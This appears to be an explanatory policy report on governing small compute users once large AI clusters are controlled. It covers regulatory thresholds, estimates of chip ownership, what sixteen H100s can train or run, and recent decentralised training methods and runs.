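# Governing many small compute users once large compute clusters are controlled

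## How large compute clusters are controlled

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) through control of the processing power used to build and run it. It first became law in October 2022, when the United States banned sales of the most advanced AI chips to Chinese organisations. Several governments have since included computing power in their rules on AI models. Most of these rules apply only above a large amount of computing power, so they exempt a university laboratory with a few dozen chips or a student who bought a graphics card for games. Regulators have had little reason to worry about such users while the most capable models came from a few enormous data centres. If those data centres came under firm control, anyone who wanted to avoid the rules would have a reason to use smaller clusters, and regulators would have to decide whether and how to respond.

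### Measuring compute

In this field, "compute" means processing power and the chips that supply it. Its basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The size of a training run, the process in which a model learns from data, is measured in total FLOP, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. A few chips can therefore do the same training run as many chips if they are given enough time.

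A cluster is a set of AI chips connected so that they can work on one task. Analysts usually measure chip speed against Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip that performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. They convert mixed stocks of chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total speed. US export rules instead use total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the operation. One H100 has a TPP of 990 × 16, or 15,840.

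Running a trained model is called inference. A single chatbot answer uses a tiny fraction of the compute that went into training the model, but popular services produce so many answers that inference now uses most AI compute. Regulations that limit only training do not restrict the use of models that already exist. Anyone with suitable hardware can download and run an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published its trained parameters.

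### Why large clusters are governable

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for regulating AI through its hardware. Data, algorithms and trained models are information, which is easy to copy, whereas chips are physical objects. According to the paper, compute has four properties that the other ingredients of AI mostly lack: it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and it comes from a concentrated supply chain. All four are strongest in large data centres and weaken at different rates as users have less compute.

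Large clusters are easier to detect than small ones. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and a site on that scale needs land, permits and a power connection. Inspectors can find most such sites in satellite images, but the images don't show what the chips inside are doing, and most large data centres hold ordinary servers. An eight-chip H100 server draws 10.2 kilowatts, so sixteen chips need about 20 kilowatts, roughly as much as two or three home chargers for electric cars, and satellites can't detect them.

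Excludability means that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Regulators can use this at large scale because the holder and the user are often different parties. Most AI developers rent chips from a few cloud companies, which can refuse a customer or cut one off. They can do the same to a customer who rents eight chips, provided that somebody is willing to check the many accounts of that size. This does not work on a person who uses a chip in their own computer at home, because the holder and the user are the same person and the state has no intermediary that can cut off access.

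Compute is easy to count even at small scales, since a gaming card has a specification sheet just as an H100 does, but the count becomes less informative. Sastry and colleagues argue that training compute is a good rough proxy for capability, and hence for risk, among general-purpose models at the frontier. Specialised models can be highly capable with much less compute, so low training compute is weaker evidence that a model is harmless than high training compute is that a model is powerful. AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, reached superhuman performance with fewer than 10²³ FLOP, about a hundredth of what was used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

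The supply chain is the most lopsided of the four. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the world's most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. Nvidia designs more than 90% of graphics processors for data centres. A regulator could in principle count every data-centre chip as it leaves the factory. Consumer cards come from a similarly small number of companies, but they spread through shops and second-hand sales and are hard to separate from other products that contain modern chips. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips produced in 2022, and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips.

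Because that share is so small, a government can regulate the riskiest hardware and leave nearly all other computing alone. The paper's first safeguard is therefore to exclude small-scale compute. The paper also notes that this separation may not last, since nothing fundamental rules out training a model on many linked gaming cards, though in February 2024 it described massively decentralised training as technically infeasible.

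### Where the lines run

A threshold is the amount of compute above which a legal duty begins. Lawmakers and treaty drafters have set thresholds for training runs and for hardware. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI developers, base theirs on the total FLOP used in training. Other rules base theirs on hardware, regardless of how its owner uses it. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, included both kinds of threshold.

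The newest hardware threshold took effect in the United States on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to data centres that provide more than 12 million TPP to companies that are based in China or certain other countries, or whose ultimate parent is. The strictest thresholds have only been proposed, in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that regards superhuman AI as an extinction risk (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025).

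The table's H100 column puts all the rules on one scale. For hardware rules, it is a direct conversion. For training rules, it gives the number of H100s that would complete such a run in 90 days at 30% of their peak speed, the rate of use Sastry and colleagues assume.

| What it counts | Rule | Threshold | Roughly, in H100s | Consequence above it | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
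| Training run | EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | 4,300 | Presumption of "systemic risk"; duties to notify, evaluate and reduce risks | In force |
| Training run | California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 43,000 | Duties to publish safety information and report serious incidents | In force |
| Training run | Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ FLOP; 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | 43,000; 43 | Duty to notify the government and share safety tests | Revoked |
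| Training run | MIRI draft treaty | 10²² FLOP; 10²⁴ FLOP | 4; 430 | Approval and monitoring above the lower figure; ban above the higher | Proposed |
| Hardware | Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁰ operations per second in one data centre, with fast networking | 101,000 | Duty to report the cluster | Revoked |
| Hardware | US remote-access rule | 12,000,000 TPP | 758 | Export licence | In force |
| Hardware | MIRI draft treaty | 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | Ban outside monitored facilities | Proposed |

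The remote-access rule's limit converts to about 758 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,840). ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* rounds this to 760 and describes it as "a very small cluster's worth". Scher and colleagues price sixteen H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so 758 would cost about $24 million. Although that is a substantial sum, the cluster is small compared with the 101,000 chips of the old executive order, which would cost more than $3 billion at the same rate.

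The hardware figures do not correspond closely to the training figures. A cluster of 758 H100s could complete a run of about 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, which is above the draft treaty's ban but less than a fifth of the EU threshold. The draft treaty's own figures are also mismatched. Sixteen H100s, the most it allows outside monitored sites, would pass 10²² FLOP in under a month. Their owner would need approval for a run that large, but because the site is unmonitored, the authorities would depend on the owner to ask for it.

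Rules that apply only at the highest compute thresholds almost certainly leave out small users. Sastry and colleagues wrote that no individual, university laboratory or start-up would operate at 10²⁶ FLOP, because renting that much compute would cost at least $100 million. That figure is based on a run the size of GPT-4's, 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the same assumptions, 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $520 million, which strengthens their point.

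It holds for a fixed quantity of compute, though, and what a fixed quantity can achieve keeps rising. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. If that continued for six years, one H100 could train roughly what 729 can train now. They conclude that on this trend ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and they think it would be wrong to try. They propose restricting research into better algorithms instead, which is a drastic remedy. The estimate is also an average of past progress, which may not continue at the same pace for six more years.

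### How much control exists today

Large compute clusters are only partly controlled so far. As of early December 2026, no state is known to cap the size of the clusters that companies may build domestically. The EU and California impose duties on very large training runs but allow runs of any size. The US requirement to report large clusters lapsed with the executive order. Scher and colleagues, who want a cap, acknowledge that there is not yet the political will for their treaty.

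Existing controls cover who can get chips across borders. The remote-access rule extends them from shipping chips to renting access to them. When announcing the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security in the US Commerce Department said the aim was to keep buyers from getting round chip restrictions through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). ChinaTalk reads the rule as leaving out data centres inside the United States, so that a Chinese company renting in Virginia is not covered, and considers it an open question whether the Commerce Department will enforce the rule at all.

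The same rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. The Trump administration had already announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the repeal removed a licence exception for "Low Processing Performance", which was meant for small orders.

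Policies for small users are therefore mostly plans for a later stage, but the pressure that would make them necessary is already visible in one place. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that Chinese companies have obtained Nvidia compute by renting it abroad and by buying cards that comply with the export rules, and that both sources are running short.

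### Who the small users are

A small user is anyone who owns or rents less compute than the threshold of the rule under discussion, so a company can be small under one rule but not another. For example, a company with 700 H100s is small under the remote-access rule but has more than forty times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. Some small users would also be much easier for a regulator to find than others.

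Firms and universities with modest clusters of their own are the easiest small users to govern. They have a legal address, so a regulator who wanted to register them could contact them by mail. They generally buy from established suppliers, and their machines stay in one room for years.

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes remote access as using computing power in another company's data centre, typically for rent, while the provider keeps the hardware. A cloud provider can see how much computing power each account uses but not what the same customer rents elsewhere, so a customer who rents a small amount from each of several providers may be using a large amount in total.

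Owners of consumer graphics cards are far more numerous, and most have no interest in training AI. They bought their cards for games or video editing, often second-hand, and public authorities usually have no record of who they are. Informal resellers may never run a model, but they matter because manufacturers lose track of the chips they resell. The sums involved can be large. Downing put the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips at $2.8 million in November 2026.

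Volunteer networks are the hardest to fit into existing law. In these networks, many people contribute machines over the internet to train a model together, and no single party is in control. Each member might own only one card while the network as a whole exceeds a legal threshold. The hardware test in Executive Order 14110 counted only chips in a single data centre, so it would not have covered a volunteer network of any size.

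## What small users hold and what they can do with it

Nobody has counted the AI chips that small users hold. The best public figures cover the largest owners, and small users hold an unknown share of the rest.

### Chips outside the largest companies

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 63% of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025. By then chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. If chips take three months to install, as Epoch AI assumes, perhaps 16 million of them were running.

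The other 29% is about 5.8 million H100-equivalents, and very large owners hold much of it too. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts CoreWeave at about 852,000. CoreWeave is the largest of the "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Elon Musk's xAI had about 550,000. Chinese companies together held just over 5% of the world total, or about a million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Subtracting these leaves about 3.4 million, a sixth of the world's AI compute.

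Larger owners probably hold most of that sixth too. Epoch AI thinks that the smaller neoclouds, which number at least in the dozens, may own the majority of the Nvidia chips in this group. If they do, everyone else in the group owns fewer than 1.7 million H100-equivalents in total, including the 120,000 that Tesla reported in September 2025. Epoch AI's *FAQ* also lists government-backed national projects, companies that buy chips to keep their data private, and research bodies such as the US national laboratories. Some of the chips are in China illegally. University departments and small firms therefore own at most a few per cent of the world's AI chips, and possibly well under one per cent.

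Small owners' compute is hard to estimate more exactly because it is counted in a residual category, so every error about a large owner changes that category's total. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that in April 2026 Epoch found it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips properly, which had inflated the "Other" category by around a million H100-equivalents. That is more than many guesses at the total compute small owners hold. Most of the underlying sales estimates could also be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

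Ownership figures leave out people who rent, because Epoch AI counts rented chips as belonging to the cloud company. AI laboratories use a much smaller share of chips than one might expect. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The large companies use many of the remaining chips for advertising, search and their own research, and rent out the rest to customers of every size. There seems to be no public estimate of how much goes to customers who rent only a few chips at a time. This gap is a problem for regulators because renting is the cheapest way for a small user to get good hardware.

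The big owners keep many of their chips outside the largest data centres. The largest known AI data centre has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. The sites in Epoch's *Largest AI Data Center* dataset held 5.2 million H100-equivalents in March 2026, about 26% of world capacity, and Epoch doubts that it has missed many of the biggest. The other three-quarters must be in sites that are smaller or less conspicuous, so a regime that monitored only the most visible sites would miss most of the world's AI compute. Most of the missed sites presumably belong to the same large companies, which a regulator can reach through their head offices.

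Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, small owners could lose market share every year and still end each year with more compute.

### Gaming cards and volunteered machines

These counts omit consumer hardware. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers dedicated AI chips from five designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Manufacturers ship tens of millions of consumer graphics cards a year, but that number is a poor measure of their use for AI. Many of the cards are slow or have too little memory, and nearly all are in computers that their owners use for something else.

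If the average gaming card were a tenth as fast as an H100 and ten million owners made theirs available, the total would be a million H100-equivalents, about what all Chinese companies officially held at the end of 2025. Both figures are assumptions, and the second is a very generous one. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) ask other researchers for a precise estimate of what consumer cards and small or medium clusters could contribute together, but do not attempt one.

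Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lend their computers to simulate how proteins move, had about 280,000 graphics processors and 4.8 million ordinary processors at its peak. It was the first pool of computers to pass 10¹⁸ operations per second, and Kryś and colleagues calculate that the graphics processors supplied around 94% of its speed. In theory, about 1,000 H100s can also reach 10¹⁸ operations per second when working on 16-bit numbers.

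The comparison overstates what the volunteers could contribute to AI training. Folding@home sends each machine a separate piece of work, so the machines don't need to exchange data while they do it. Computers that train one model together must keep exchanging their results, which is much harder over home internet connections. For this reason, Kryś and colleagues warn against converting the project's speed into AI terms. The project is better evidence of how many people will lend their machines to a cause they like. If the same number of volunteers each contributed a card a tenth as fast as an H100, they would supply 28,000 H100-equivalents, far more than any hardware threshold now in force.

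Even less is known about the second-hand market, which has no reliable count. The length of time that chips stay in frontier training gives one clue about future supply. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. At that median, the H100, released in 2022, would leave frontier training around 2026. Its owners may not sell then, because demand for older chips is strong enough that Epoch AI assumes CoreWeave will retire none of its stock in 2026. When large companies do replace their H100s, the buyers are likely to include many users of whom regulators have no record.

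### What sixteen H100s can train

MIRI's draft treaty limits unmonitored sites to sixteen H100s. These cost about $500,000, which a small company or a well-funded department could afford.

At full speed, sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. Real training runs fall well short of full speed, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At 40% of the peak, which is somewhat better than the 30% used for the table of thresholds above, the cluster completes about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year:

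16 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10²³

A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the size at which the draft treaty's ban begins, would therefore take the cluster five years, and one of 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold, would take fifty. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and would take 2,500 years.

These times assume that everything goes right. Developers usually make many trial runs before the final one, and a small team would also have to find the data and the expertise. The owner of sixteen H100s therefore cannot compete with the leading companies on large general-purpose models.

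Better algorithms shorten the times, however. Suppose that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of *g* each year. A model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today will take 10²⁵ ÷ *g*ᵗ after *t* years. The cluster can do a fiftieth of 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, so the model comes within one year's reach once *g*ᵗ = 50, or after

*t* = ln 50 ÷ ln *g* years.

The wait then depends on *g*, and estimates of *g* range from about 3 to about 60. The draft treaty uses the lower figure, which is close to a 2024 result by Anson Ho and others at Epoch AI. They compared a decade of language models and found that the compute required for a given performance had halved roughly every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of five to fourteen months. Across that interval alone, the wait in the example ranges from 2.4 to 6.6 years.

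In 2025, Ho and different co-authors placed the results of many benchmarks on a single scale and estimated the rate at about 6. The highest estimate comes from Aaron Scher, the lead author of the draft treaty, who argued tentatively in December 2025 that the rate might be as high as 60. Scher was estimating catch-up progress, meaning how much less compute later developers need to match an existing model.

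| Yearly factor *g* | Who proposes it | Wait with the same 16 H100s | Wait with the same budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Draft treaty; close to Ho and others in 2024 | 3.6 years | 2.8 years |
| 6 | Ho and others in 2025 | 2.2 years | 1.9 years |
| 60 | Scher in 2025 | 1.0 year | 0.9 years |

The last column accounts for better hardware. Computation per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years, according to Epoch AI, so $500,000 will buy a faster cluster later. The difference is modest, which suggests that a cap on how many H100-equivalents a person may own would do little to offset progress in algorithms.

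A rate of 60 is probably a poor guide to what isolated small users could achieve. Developers catching up to stronger models can train on text those models have written, and they already know the goal is reachable. The figure is more relevant while strong models are freely available to learn from, as they are now.

All three numbers are also uncertain because researchers found these improvements while companies were testing ideas on larger and larger clusters. If governments restricted those clusters, the improvements might come more slowly, and small users would benefit less. If governments only supervised them, progress could continue at its present rate, and the findings would spread to everyone else through publications and job changes.

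Even at the lower rate, extrapolation suggests that training a model as capable as GPT-4 from scratch is already at the edge of what a small cluster could do. GPT-4, the world's best public language model when it came out in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. If requirements have fallen threefold each year since then, matching it at the end of 2026 would take about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, or around a year and a half on sixteen H100s.

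### Using models that others have trained

Very few small users would take that route, because they can download something better than GPT-4 for free. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The gap averaged 8 points, which Epoch AI compares to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was similar, at three months and 7 points. The real lag may be longer than either estimate, since some developers tune their models to do well on public tests.

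The owner of sixteen H100s could download several generations of newer models in the time it would take to train an old one on them. Forecasts of what small users will be able to do next year should probably start with what large developers are about to publish.

The hardware needed to run a downloaded model depends mainly on the model's size. A model consists of parameters, the numbers set during training, and a chip must hold them in memory to run the model at a useful speed. Developers once stored each parameter in 32 bits but now often use 8 or 4. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, a top gaming card with 32 gigabytes of memory can hold at most about 60 billion parameters, and fewer in practice because the text the model is processing also takes up memory.

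The leading open-weight models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, too many for smaller hardware, but they fit on a single server with eight H100s. Such a server has 640 gigabytes of memory and could hold a trillion parameters at 4 bits. The draft treaty's limit of sixteen H100s would therefore stop owners from training a frontier model but would hardly restrict which published models they could run.

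Models that fit on a gaming card are further behind. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single top-end card could run models as good as the frontier had been six to twelve months earlier. Even at the longer end of that range, a hobbyist was one year behind companies that spend billions of dollars on hardware. The estimate is more than a year old, and the lag may have grown or shrunk since.

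Small users can also adapt what they download. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, so that it becomes better at a particular task or behaves differently. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, a fragment of text somewhat shorter than a word. Fine-tuning a model of 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens therefore takes

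6 × 70 billion × 100 million ≈ 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP,

which sixteen H100s could finish in under two hours. The strictest threshold anyone has proposed for training runs, at 10²² FLOP, is more than 200 times higher. Rules that count only the FLOP of the new run would never notice this one, although the finished model might be far more capable than anything its owner could have trained from scratch.

Distillation is another way to benefit from a large training run. A developer collects a strong model's answers and trains a smaller model to imitate them. The smaller model is usually weaker than the strong one but better than it would have been without those answers, and it may be small enough to run on a gaming graphics card. Kryś and colleagues list distillation among the main ways in which AI capabilities spread, along with better algorithms and more efficient hardware.

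All of this depends on a supply of strong models. If large developers stopped publishing theirs, by choice or because the law required it, small users would have only old models and those they could train themselves. How slowly they train, as calculated on the previous pages, would then begin to matter. Kryś and colleagues expect volunteer training to become more significant in that case. But nobody can take back a model that is already on thousands of private disks. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls the risk of misuse from openly releasing a dangerous model persistent and irreversible.

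Small users lack scale. Running one copy of a model is cheap, but running thousands in parallel still takes specialised hardware that is usually in large clusters and costs more than most people can afford, as Kryś and colleagues point out. A small user with a strong open-weight model might be able to write one persuasive letter as well as a large company could, but couldn't write a million different ones in an afternoon.

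This limit is weakening as well. Epoch AI reports that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level chosen. That range is so wide that only the direction is useful for planning. Epoch AI also reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps, grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while its compute grew by a factor of 2.6. A given amount of hardware could therefore do almost 1.8 times as much of this work as a year before.

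### Which dangers reach small users first

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of falling compute requirements. More people can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and everyone gets more performance for the same money (the performance effect). On a graph of performance against investment, the access effect moves the curve to the left and the performance effect moves the same curve up. Both effects happen at once.

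The paper illustrates this with three developers who have large, moderate and small budgets. The developer with the large budget is the first to reach a new capability. As efficiency improves, the one with the moderate budget reaches it too, but by the time the capability has spread, those with more money have advanced substantially further. Small users therefore keep gaining capabilities but don't catch up.

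The sixteen H100s fit this pattern. With *g* at 3, their owner waits 3.6 years for a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, the largest runs would grow about 300 times during the wait, and their developers would benefit from the same fiftyfold improvement in algorithms. That growth may well become unaffordable, but it would have to stop almost entirely for the small cluster to catch up.

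Small users are unlikely to be the first to cause harms that require an advantage over everyone else, such as beating the best available defences or dominating a market, because someone with more compute will usually have a better model. Other harms require only a certain level of skill, which does not rise as the best models improve. A model that can help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen can still do so when a much better model exists in a guarded data centre. Small users therefore become able to cause these harms, though later than users with more compute.

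Large developers will normally reach such a capability first, so governments can learn about it from them and use the delay to prepare. AISI makes this argument about cyberattacks, saying that while open-weight models lag behind, defenders can use the best closed systems to fix weaknesses before attackers have similar tools without the same safeguards.

Open-weight models trail frontier models by less than a year, on two recent estimates. In July 2026 AISI put the lag in cyber capabilities at four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. In October Epoch AI found a lag of six to seven months, using its own index and a newer Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.3. The estimates differ somewhat and use different tests, so it is not clear that the lag is still shrinking. In April 2026 two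 closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen since it began testing. If the usual lag applies to those jumps too, open-weight models of similar ability are due about now.

Some of the feared uses are already cheap. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test from October in which GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on a web browser for roughly $1,000 each. This was a research exercise, though, and effects on the public have so far been hard to find. Polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos in June and September 2026 showed no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. The polls would miss attacks on companies or governments and were only three months apart, but they count against the idea that wider access immediately leads to widespread harm.

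Specialised models are the main exception to this order of events because they need far less compute. Sixteen H100s could complete a training run the size of AlphaFold 2's in about six months. A small group with unusual data or expertise could therefore build a dangerous specialised model before any large company had thought of it. The authorities would then have no warning from an earlier discovery and no time to prepare.

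## Training one model on many scattered machines

A small user who cannot train a large model alone could try to train one with others. The main obstacle has been that internet connections are far too slow for the usual training methods. Since 2023, researchers have developed methods that need much less communication between machines, and several groups have used them to train models with billions of parameters on machines in different countries.

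### Why training needs fast links

A model learns in small steps. At each step, a chip runs the model on a batch of text and calculates how to change every parameter so that the model would have predicted that text slightly better. The list of these changes is called the gradient. To save time, developers usually put copies of the model on many groups of chips and give each copy different text. After each step, the copies average their gradients and apply the same change, which keeps them identical. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the copies do this several times a second.

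The gradient contains one number for every parameter, so each exchange is about as large as the model itself. Data centres have special networks for this, and *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) gives their speeds as hundreds of gigabytes per second between chips in one server and tens of gigabytes per second between servers. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second, which is thousands of times slower. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that at this upload speed, one exchange for DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, would take about eight days and the whole training run about 5,000 years.

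Unreliable machines are another problem. No copy of the model can start the next training step until every copy has finished the last one, so a single broken chip stops them all. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in a professionally run cluster and still had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Volunteers who switch off their computers at night would cause many more.

### Synchronising every few hundred steps

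Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, showed that the copies do not have to exchange anything after most steps. Their method, developed at Google DeepMind, repeats a cycle:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains its copy for *H* steps without contacting the others.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with, and the sites average these differences.
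4. The sites use the average to update the starting model, and all of them begin the next cycle from the result.

With *M* sites, the average difference is

Δ = (1/*M*) × Σ (θ_start − θ_m),

where θ_start is the shared model at the beginning of the cycle and θ_m is site *m*'s copy at the end. Subtracting Δ from θ_start would simply give the average of all the copies. Douillard and colleagues got much better models by adding momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next.

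In a run of *N* steps where each exchange has size *S*, ordinary training sends *N* × *S* from each site. The new method exchanges only once every *H* steps, so it sends *N* × *S* ÷ *H*. For example, if a model has 10 billion parameters and stores each change in 32 bits, one exchange is 40 gigabytes. Over 100,000 steps, a site that uploaded after every step would send 4 million gigabytes, which would take two years at 500 megabits per second. With *H* = 500, the site would do the same amount of computing but upload only 200 times, sending 8,000 gigabytes in about a day and a half.

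Each of the 200 uploads is still 40 gigabytes and takes almost eleven minutes. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a Google paper, describes a version that sends the model in pieces at different times, so the chips can keep working during the transfer. Developers can also compress the updates. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) sent only the largest changes, stored them in 2 bits each, and saved the remainder to add to the next round. This made the updates more than 146 times smaller. Their sites spent 70 seconds communicating for every 20 minutes of computing.

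The loss of quality is small in small experiments. *OpenDiLoCo* (2024) repeated the method with eight copies of a 150-million-parameter model and *H* = 500. The resulting model had a perplexity of 13.73, compared with 13.68 for ordinary training on the same amount of data. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

The loss of quality grows with the number of copies, because copies that train separately diverge. Epoch AI looked at the results in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) and found that going from one copy to eight reduced quality as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern continued to 10,000 copies, which nobody has come close to testing, the run would need about six times as much compute as a centralised one.

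These methods all need sites that can hold the whole model, which rules out gaming cards for large models. Pluralis Research, the start-up behind *Agora*, gives each machine only a few of the model's layers, and the machines pass intermediate results along a chain, compressed about a hundredfold. This approach suits larger models better because computation grows with the square of a model's width, while traffic grows only in proportion to the width. Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, go further by training each block of layers towards its own goal, but so far only at a very small scale.

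### One coordinator or many contributors

Policy writers often confuse two kinds of project that use the same methods. Kryś and colleagues propose calling it "distributed training" when one organisation coordinates a run across several distant sites, and "decentralised training" when a community contributes the machines and no central body coordinates them.

Distributed training is mainly for large companies. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 in several data centres, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5. The usual motive is electricity, since a company may find it easier to get one gigawatt at each of ten sites than ten gigawatts at a single site. In *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, Epoch AI sketches a 10-gigawatt run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but expects companies to build single sites of several gigawatts first. Google's researchers also want runs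 to continue when chips fail. In their simulation of 2.4 million chips, each failing about once a year, one tightly linked group did useful work 40% of the time, while sixteen loosely linked groups did so 86% of the time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the method has also been used to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States.

This kind of training causes few new problems for a regulator, because the sites are still large and one company is responsible for all of them. A rule that counts the FLOP of the whole run still works, although a rule that counts the chips in one building might not.

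Start-ups and volunteers carry out decentralised training. Kryś and colleagues estimate that the best-known start-ups had raised about $145 million in venture capital by mid-2025, a small sum in an industry that spends billions on single data centres. None of their systems was fully decentralised then, and the two largest runs of 2026 also relied on central services.

### What the runs have produced

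Volunteers were training small models together several years ago. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a group that finished a training run on consumer hardware in 22 days. The same run would have taken one eight-chip server more than three months. The table lists larger runs whose size is known. The test results for the first three come from Lidin and colleagues, who ran the same seven tests on every model. The FLOP figure for Consilience uses the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

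| Run | Developer and date | Parameters | FLOP | Participants | Compared with centralised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect, 2024 | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 approved sites, 112 H100s | Below LLaMA-2-7B on all seven tests |
| Consilience | Nous Research, 2025 | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved sites only | Below LLaMA-2-7B on all seven |
| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI, 2026 | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10²³ | At least 70, on average 17 at a time | Above LLaMA-2-70B on two of seven, within six points on the rest |
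| Pluralis-8B | Pluralis Research, May–June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | 330 machines, about 60 at a time, plus the company's own | Slightly worse training loss; 63% as efficient as an H100 cluster |

Covenant-72B is by far the strongest of these. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in which guessing earns about 25%, it scored 67.1%, against 32.7% for INTELLECT-1 and 24.2% for Consilience. LLaMA-2-70B, which used nearly twice as much compute as Covenant-72B, scored 65.6%. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is rough because the models were trained on different data. LLaMA-2-70B dates from July 2023, so the best decentralised model had caught up with an open-weight model more than two and a half years old.

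Covenant-72B's organisers expected every participant to bring at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, so it was not a hobbyist project. Eight B200s are together about as fast as eighteen H100s, which would have put each participant over the limit of sixteen in MIRI's draft treaty.

Pluralis-8B is better evidence of what ordinary cards can do. Pluralis limited outside contributors to consumer and workstation cards and one modest type of data-centre card, and machines joined 669 times and left 607 times without stopping the run. But the pool was only about as fast as 40 H100s, and Pluralis supplied at least 30% of that itself because it kept the first and last stages of the model on its own machines. Pluralis claims that the run nearly matched centralised training, but the centralised run covered only 27,000 of the 60,000 steps and used the same compression, so the comparison doesn't measure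 any quality lost to compression.

Smaller experiments support the same conclusion. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) reports training a 2-billion-parameter model over the internet on sixteen separate graphics cards, with results comparable to those of centralised training.

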